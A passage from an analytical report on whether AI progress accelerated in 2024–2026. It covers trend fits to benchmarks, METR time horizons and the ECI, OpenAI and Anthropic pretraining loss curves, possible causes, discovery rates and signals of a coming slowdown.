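| Piecewise linear | A line with at most one bend | The pace may have changed once, at any date |
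| Log-augmented linear | a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | The pace rises by the same amount every year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Acceleration whose shape depends on p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | The pace rises by the same percentage every year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | The score becomes infinite at time t₀ |

Time horizons went in as logarithms, so a straight line already means exponential growth, and the exponential curve means something faster still.

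Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. Separating reasoning models from other models gave the best predictions overall. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. But several accelerating curves did well on any one measure, including one that reaches infinity on a fixed date. The test can therefore reject steady progress without showing which curve should replace it.

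WeirdML was the exception, and a straight line predicted it best. Its rules give a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers haven't focused their recent reinforcement learning on that kind of work. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a break in the trend hard to detect.

Epoch AI cautions that the three accelerating measures lean heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can easily train models on them. This shared focus also means the measures aren't fully independent. The winning curve reflects some hindsight too, because even with the later scores hidden, everyone knew by 2026 that reasoning models had mattered.

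An analyst also has to decide which models to count. If a company starts releasing models twice as often, progress can seem to speed up on a chart of record-holders even though the actual pace hasn't changed. To guard against this, Epoch AI prepared its data in four ways, including one that fills in the days between records with a straight line. Its main conclusions held in all four.

### ECI and time-horizon trends

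Epoch AI dates the break in the ECI to April 2024, after which the best score rose 90% faster than before. It dates the break in time horizons to October 2024, after which they grew 40% faster.

METR's own figures imply a larger change. The old seven-month doubling time came from a paper by Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and others (2025), which timed human experts on three sets of tasks. The paper mentioned a possible speed-up in 2024, but based on only six models. METR's revised doubling time for recent models is about 3.5 months, or tenfold growth a year, according to *METR Time Horizons*. The estimates of a 40% speed-up and a full doubling of the pace differ partly because analysts use different years as the baseline.

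Uncertainty about how long tasks take humans affects METR's doubling time less than it affects the horizons. METR had treated these human times as exactly known. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in them, including from failed human attempts and tasks whose times METR had only estimated. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a consistent error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

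An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount moves the line up or down without changing its slope, but it still shifts the date when AI is forecast to reach a given horizon. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which shifts that date by a little over four months at the pace of November 2026. ErnestScribbler couldn't test one bias that would change the slope. If METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, their faster times would make those tasks look shorter than they are.

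METR ran a similar before-and-after comparison inside Anthropic for its November assessment. Over eleven weeks, METR staff studied internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous 18 months, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

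The multiple fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR left open whether this was because Anthropic's older models were better than their scores implied or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with a sudden jump when Anthropic developed its larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace. METR had argued against a jump alone, but a jump combined with a smaller change in slope also fits the data quite well. The choice of fit affects forecasts because a jump doesn't repeat. If the old pace was 15 points a year, multiples of 1.9 and 1.63 differ by about 4 points a year, so the gap between the two forecasts grows each year by about three months of progress at the old pace.

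### What the published loss curves show

OpenAI's loss record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight segments to this record, leaving out OpenAI's unreleased model. That gave their rates of 0.022 a year before February 2026 and 0.156 a year afterwards, which makes the second segment 7.1 times as steep as the first. METR now gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

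GPT-4o's loss of about 0.90 means that it typically gave the correct next token a probability of 41%. The unreleased model's loss of 0.732 corresponds to 48%. At the rate since February, that probability rises by about a sixth each year, compared with about 2% at the old rate.

The size of the acceleration depends heavily on how fast loss fell in the slow years before the break. If OpenAI's loss had been falling by 0.05 a year, the same recent progress would count as a threefold acceleration. OpenAI also spent part of 2026 returning to a loss it had already reached. GPT-4.5 scored 0.876 in February 2025, and Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.5 scored about the same when it was released a year or more later. From GPT-4.5 to the unreleased model, loss fell by about 0.08 a year, which is nearly four times the old rate but only half the rate since February 2026.

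Part of the curve's shape could come from the measurement. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for this. If the newer tokenizer splits code into fewer, longer pieces, each piece is harder to predict, and progress between those models would look smaller than it was. That might explain some of the flat stretch, but the change came in 2024, too early to explain a break in 2026. OpenAI also acknowledges that its test sample is small. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape may be an artefact, which Mowshowitz doubts but doesn't rule out.

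On December 4, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve, which runs from the first Claude to its latest internal models. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had never levelled off.

The two curves don't show which company has the better base model. Each measures loss on the company's own data and in its own units, so only the shapes are comparable, as Faisal explains. Code full of standard phrases is easier to predict than prose, so a lower loss may just reflect an easier test. A shared test wouldn't entirely solve the problem, because a model has an advantage on text that resembles its training data. For this reason, Patel and Han used benchmark scores instead of loss to compare models trained on different collections of text.

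Changing the test data can also affect the shapes by altering the ratio between the two slopes, for instance if a developer's recent gains are mostly in code and its test contains mostly prose. Changing the unit doesn't affect the ratio, because it multiplies both slopes by the same number.

If OpenAI's base models improved so much faster in 2026, the ECI should show a matching break, but neither it nor METR's own capability index does. In a December 5 note that Techkoll summarises, Megan Kinniment and two colleagues at METR propose that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens. Benchmarks usually let a model write at length before it answers. OpenAI's models could have improved mainly by making better use of that extra output in 2024 and 2025, and mainly through better pretraining in 2026. Their overall capability would then have grown fairly steadily. METR offers this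 only as a possible explanation, in a format that it reviews less thoroughly than its research reports.

When claims spread in 2024 that AI progress had stalled, loss did not capture the improvements from reinforcement learning. Capability scores may have a similar problem now, because they may not show a change in pretraining. A forecaster who tracks only one of these measures will eventually mistake a change in method for a change in the pace of progress.

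### Why progress sped up

By late 2026, then, analysts had found breaks in several measures, at different dates and of very different sizes:

| Measure | When the pace changed | New pace as a multiple of the old |
|---|---|---|
| ECI, best model from any developer | April 2024 | 1.9 |
| METR time horizon | During 2024 | 1.4 (Epoch AI) to 2 (METR's revised trend) |
| Anthropic's version of the ECI | October 2025 | 1.9, or 1.1 to 2.9 across other analyses |
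| OpenAI's pretraining loss | February 2026 | 7, or 4 to 10 across other fits |
| Anthropic's pretraining loss | During 2026 | Higher, but less clearly so |

The cause matters because some causes last and others run out.

**AI is speeding up research.** METR guesses that this accounts for most of Anthropic's current acceleration. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, where AI is a plausible cause. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Cotra also thinks that simply extrapolating a compounding acceleration gives superintelligence within a year.

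If this explanation is right, progress should stay fast or get faster. It explains OpenAI's loss less naturally, because help from AI should build up gradually and take months to reach a finished base model. According to Lorica, Pachocki expects AI to help produce a burst of advances in training algorithms as early as 2027, which suggests that much of AI's contribution to pretraining is still to come.

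**Delayed research arrived all at once.** In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years while its researchers kept finding improvements. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition together. Spud dates from about March 2026, which matches the bend in the loss curve.

**OpenAI caught up on compute.** Its stock of chips grew throughout those two years, so once it had fixed its pretraining problems, it could make several large increases in compute in quick succession. gw combines this with the backlog of research. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months, so the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 left enough time for one. gw doesn't claim to have proved any of this but considers it the leading explanation.

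Clearing a backlog and catching up on compute can each happen only once. If they caused most of the break, OpenAI's loss should soon start falling more slowly again. From 0.732 in November 2026, the loss would fall to 0.71 in a year at the old rate and to 0.58 at the recent rate. That gap is large enough that one or two new base models should help show which rate holds. Raschka's missing graph would help sooner, by showing how much compute models needed to reach their loss. The usual amount would suggest a catch-up in compute, while much less would suggest better methods, whether people or AI found them.

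**Anthropic's recent speed-up may have the same cause as OpenAI's earlier one.** The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a running page begun in 2024), looked at each company's best ECI scores separately. OpenAI sped up about twofold in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and has improved steadily since. Anthropic's twofold speed-up came only in late 2025. Nobody has seen one company double its pace twice, so nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's speed-up may be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, a year or more later.

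*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause Anthropic's acceleration. But Anthropic could have moved compute into reinforcement learning without growing the total any faster. METR also thinks that factors other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025, when nostalgebraist dates the break. However, reinforcement learning leaves pretraining loss almost unchanged, so it can't explain why Anthropic's loss fell faster in 2026.

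No single explanation covers every row of the table. A backlog and a compute catch-up best fit the timing of OpenAI's loss. Late gains from reinforcement learning could explain how Anthropic's acceleration began. AI assistance better explains why it has continued, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that would settle this. Extending either company's 2026 pace for several years is therefore risky. A careful forecaster would run one forecast in which the pace lasts and another in which it fades during 2027.

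A total can grow at an increasing rate even when none of its parts do. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the revenue of frontier AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total accelerated as Anthropic became a larger part of it. If one company with $10 billion in revenue grows 3.5-fold a year and another with $1 billion grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third. Likewise, if the faster company slows down after it has come to dominate the total, the whole industry will seem to slow sharply.

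### Has the rate of discovery changed?

AI developers watch benchmarks and loss closely. Discoveries are a useful outside check because it is harder to tune a model for a result that nobody has found yet. In August, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush collected public records of discoveries for METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) and looked for a change in slope around January 2026.

The number of software vulnerabilities disclosed rose sharply in 2026. In OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, it rose from 6 in all of 2025 to 39 by early August 2026. In the file-transfer tool cURL, it rose from 9 to 36 by late June. These raw counts overstate the change, because severe vulnerabilities increased more slowly than milder ones, and the number that attackers are known to have exploited grew far less.

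**Mathematics** probably sped up too, but it is harder to measure. New papers in combinatorics roughly doubled from January to July, though a paper isn't necessarily a discovery. Cunningham and Rush counted solutions to problems on well-known lists and found three in 2026 that involved AI. That count is now out of date, because the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Claude proved in November, is on three of the lists they used.

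**Optimisation** showed no clear acceleration. The study followed seven long-running efforts, including the NanoGPT speedrun, the chess program Stockfish and commercial software for planning problems. AI contributed records to two of them, but none changed slope as vulnerability counts did. Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013.

Optimisation matters most for a slowdown forecast, because making a program do the same job with less computation is close to what algorithmic progress means. If AI were already transforming that kind of work everywhere, the trend should have changed in some of the seven series. Cunningham and Rush call the result a puzzle. People may have spent far more on finding vulnerabilities, or AI may be worse at optimisation. AI companies may also be finding efficiencies and keeping them secret. The last possibility is hard to dismiss, since OpenAI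 and Google have both announced gains that their models found in the companies' own systems.

Ordinary science shows even less acceleration. In *Where is the acceleration of science?*, Brand (2026) found that papers posted online up to June contained no more figures, tables or theorems than before. Mathematical errors hadn't become rarer since 2022, and authors produced more papers mostly by working in larger groups. The number of papers grew fastest in AI itself. So the acceleration is real but visible only in some fields, as one would expect if AI improves fastest where a computer can check the answer.

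### Early signs of a slowdown

The order in which the signs appear helps to identify the cause. If investors lose confidence, construction and chip orders weaken long before model progress slows. If easy improvements to algorithms run out, chip sales can keep growing while loss levels off. A limit on how far pretraining loss can fall would flatten only the loss curve, at least at first.

A slowdown takes longer to show up clearly in measures of ability. If time horizons went from doubling every 3.6 months to doubling every 7.2, it would take about seven months for the best model's time horizon to fall to half of what the old trend predicted. The best score on Epoch AI's ECI rose by about 13 points a year between o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026. If that pace halved, the best score would be two points below trend within four months. But the margin of error on a single model's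 score is also roughly two points, so an analyst would have to wait for several releases.

Time-horizon charts can also show a slowdown that hasn't happened if the test's tasks are too short. If the longest task takes a person a week, an agent that can work for a month and one that can work for a year will both pass nearly everything, so their measured horizons will be close together. Lee (2026) warned in April that METR's chart might soon be obsolete, and Kinniment and colleagues wrote in November that the relevant abilities were getting harder to measure.

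| Measure | When a real slowdown would show | What it would look like | What could mimic it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | First, up to three years before the models it would have paid for | Construction starts and capital spending fall for several quarters in a row | One weak quarter; a pause after companies have ordered years ahead |
| Chips | Months after spending | Quarterly additions stay flat even after a new generation of chips ships | A lull between chip generations |
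| Pretraining loss | Within one or two new base models | Loss falls more slowly although training compute keeps growing | A new tokenizer or test sample; smaller base models with more reinforcement learning; a postponed run; the end of a one-time catch-up |
| Benchmarks such as the ECI | After roughly six months of releases | Several developers fall below trend, and a slower curve predicts held-out scores better | Tests that have become too easy; companies keeping their best models private; fewer releases |
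| Time horizon | After seven months or more | The doubling time lengthens on tasks that take people many hours | Too few long tasks; gains from reinforcement learning returning to their normal pace |
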